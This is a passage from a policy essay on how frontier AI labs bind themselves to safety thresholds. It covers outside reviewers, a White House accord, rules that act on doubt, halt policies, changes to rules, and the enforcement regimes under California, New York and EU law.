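Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR's staff have social ties to AI companies, the organisation shares a research centre with some lab employees, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or a family member, partner or housemate there, but not those with friends there. The comparison with banks also overstates METR's independence, since a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Gyges is right that METR cannot stop Anthropic from releasing a model. But METR did publicly dispute Anthropic's interpretation of its own evidence, which a reviewer who only wanted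 to please the company would have avoided.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

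*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates the companies later agreed on. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

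The accord's deadlines let a company hire its auditor a month before the standards have to exist. If the auditor checks the company against standards it wrote itself, modest standards will be easier to pass. Requiring the auditor to publish test results too would make a dangerous model harder to hide, but the deadlines include no such duty. The accord may contribute most by spreading outside review to companies that had done less of it. It could also let a lab that had made a stronger promise settle for less. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented its pilot as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

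### When doubt is enough

A lab that waits for proof of danger may wait for years, as Anthropic's biology tests suggest. A rule that requires action whenever the lab cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold avoids this delay and removes the advantage of leaving the question unresolved. OpenAI used such a rule for Astra. In its legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, but it gives this as an example of past practice and does not promise to do so every time.

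Anthropic's AI-research threshold shows that a commitment's standard of proof can change when it applies. Anthropic's private report did not rule out that AI had doubled the pace of the company's progress. If the rule had applied whenever Anthropic could not rule this out, the company might have had to declare in August that it had reached the threshold. The actual rule requires a positive finding, which Anthropic did not make until November.

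The cost is more false alarms. Suppose a lab tests 20 models, of which 2 are dangerous. If it acts only on proof, it catches one of them and leaves the harmless models alone. If it acts whenever it cannot rule out danger, it catches both but also acts on 6 harmless models. That makes 7 extra interventions to catch 1 extra dangerous model:

- if each intervention is a safeguard costing 10, the extra cost is 7 × 10 = 70
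- if each intervention is a halt costing 100, the extra cost is 7 × 100 = 700

If a dangerous model would cause a harm of 300, the cautious rule is worth having when it triggers a safeguard but not when it triggers a halt. A lab that acts on doubt therefore needs a first response that does little damage if the model turns out to be safe.

### Graded responses and full halts

A response that grows with the evidence also reduces what a lab gains by keeping quiet, as OpenAI's partial halt on Astra did. Anthropic has considered something similar for AI-assisted research, noting in its policy that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure and that require less demanding safeguards.

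With enough small steps, though, a lab might never reach the last one. NASA responded to each sign of O-ring damage with more analysis and kept flying. A graded policy needs a final step at which work stops and a statement of what evidence would trigger it. OpenAI has a final step, the halt at the Critical level, but it had not written a standard for restarting by the time it needed one.

Anthropic now promises a delay only if it has a clear lead or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards that it has not matched. It admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition is met. In most cases, therefore, its policy sets out steps but no fixed point at which the company must stop.

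### Hard commitments and public goals

Karnofsky argued that staff work harder towards a target they can reach. Anthropic has applied this to security. It recommends that any developer whose models reach the AI-research threshold be able to show that even the strongest states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing those models. Anthropic itself plans to fund and complete ambitious research projects on reaching that level of security. It can do this without a breakthrough, but it could complete every project and still have a model that a state can steal.

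These projects belong to Anthropic's public safety goals, which the company calls "not hard commitments". It grades its own progress, reports any goals it misses, and says it will try not to lower a goal just because it could not reach it. The best argument for such goals is that they let a lab attempt something difficult without giving it a reason to lie about the result. A research team may choose an easier project or a looser definition of success if failing means halting the company, but it can be candid if it only has to publish a disappointing grade.

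However, goals of this kind cannot stop a release. The best argument for a hard commitment is that it settles in advance what happens if the safety work fails. Other people can then plan around it, and employees who want to halt do not have to win the argument again just before a launch. If all of a lab's safety goals are voluntary, it relies on its leaders to think the matter over at the time. In the Hamburg experiment, people who had planned to think were swayed by recent good results.

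A goal suits research because a lab cannot guarantee that research will succeed. The lab can make firm promises about actions it controls, such as publishing a report by a certain date, admitting outside assessors or keeping a model away from customers until someone has checked the safeguards. Anthropic already makes some firm promises, including a risk report every three to six months. That deadline does not depend on what the tests find, so the company cannot escape it by interpreting the results favourably. Anthropic has also promised to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, but it can delay the analysis by delaying the determination.

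### Changing the rule

A lab has to be able to correct a bad rule, but a rule does little to restrain a lab that can change it just before it applies. Requiring advance notice of changes would strengthen the restraint. Anthropic must publish a new version of its policy no later than the day it takes effect. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its legal framework, and its reasons for them, within 30 days after making them. Under either arrangement, outsiders may not learn of a looser rule until it already applies.

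A lab could instead delay any loosening of its rules for six months, or apply it only to models it has not yet begun to test, while letting stricter rules take effect immediately. This would have stopped the online traders from moving their loss limits as prices fell. However, a lab might have to follow a harmful rule for another six months. An emergency exception would help only if someone other than the lab's executives could grant it.

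Publishing reasons for a change takes less effort, but the surveys about presidents suggest that a convincing explanation would help a lab abandon a good rule as well as a bad one. Requiring labs to publish their reasons would be more useful if an outside reviewer had to say whether the new evidence supported the change.

### After a breach

Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, and to someone other than the officer who runs the policy. If the company confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board and "may" tell the public. About once a year an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions. Anthropic also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. This promise may matter more than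 the annual review, because the more employees are free to speak, the harder it is to keep a crossed threshold secret.

Until recently, a lab that broke its own framework risked little more than embarrassment. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now require the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but signatories use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

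| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | Commission can enforce the AI Act's duties from August 2026 |
| If a company changes its framework | It publishes material changes and its reasons within 30 days | The same | It records what changed and why, and sends the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days |
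| If a company does not follow its framework | It breaks the law | It breaks the law | It must work out how to put this right, and may be in breach of the AI Act |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The two American laws and the European code all let a company weaken its framework, as long as the framework still meets the legal minimum. The American laws let each company choose its own thresholds. The European code goes further, because signatories may continue developing or selling a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk, but the Commission can challenge how they apply them.

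### Penalties for hiding and penalties for promising

A fine for breaking one's own promise can discourage the promise. Suppose a demanding threshold would earn a lab $20 million in trust from customers and staff. Let p be the chance that the lab later breaks its promise and regulators catch it, and F the penalty. A lab that cares only about money will publish the demanding version when:

- 20 > p × F

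If p is 10 per cent, the lab publishes as long as the penalty is below $200 million. If lawmakers raise the penalty to $300 million, it chooses a vaguer threshold that it can hardly break. A penalty for concealing test results gives no such reason to be vague, because the lab must disclose the same results however little it has promised.

California's law contains both kinds of penalty. It requires companies to follow their own frameworks, which makes a demanding framework riskier to publish. But it also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith, and it protects certain employees who report serious dangers. These provisions make it riskier to hide a crossed threshold. With fines of $1 million per violation, neither effect is likely to be large. In the example of the $900 million model, the lab saved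 $100 million by keeping quiet rather than declaring, so a single fine would not change its decision even if the regulator were certain to find out. New York's larger fine for repeat violations would not change it either.

The European fine could make concealment costly. At 3 per cent of turnover, a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be fined €600 million. Such a fine could also push companies towards vaguer criteria, but signatories cannot avoid their duties by promising less, because they must assess certain severe risks, report the results to the AI Office and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. Of the three sets of rules, the European code therefore does the most to make concealment costly, provided that officials have the expertise to question what companies send them.

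The labs already separate what the law requires from what they promise voluntarily. OpenAI's legal framework, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), prohibits releasing a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but the company's promise to halt development is in its voluntary framework. Anthropic also covers legal requirements in separate documents.

The calculation predicts this, but that does not prove the motive. Both companies wrote their voluntary policies before these laws existed, and OpenAI says the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. A company that misled the public about its voluntary policy might still break California's rule on false statements, but one that openly rewrote a promise to halt would probably owe no state penalty.

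Lawmakers could avoid penalising ambitious promises by requiring every large developer to disclose the results of specified tests on a fixed schedule, whether or not it had declared a threshold. But lawmakers would then have to choose the tests, and a test written into law would be harder to replace when it stopped being informative, as Anthropic's quick biology tests did within a few years.
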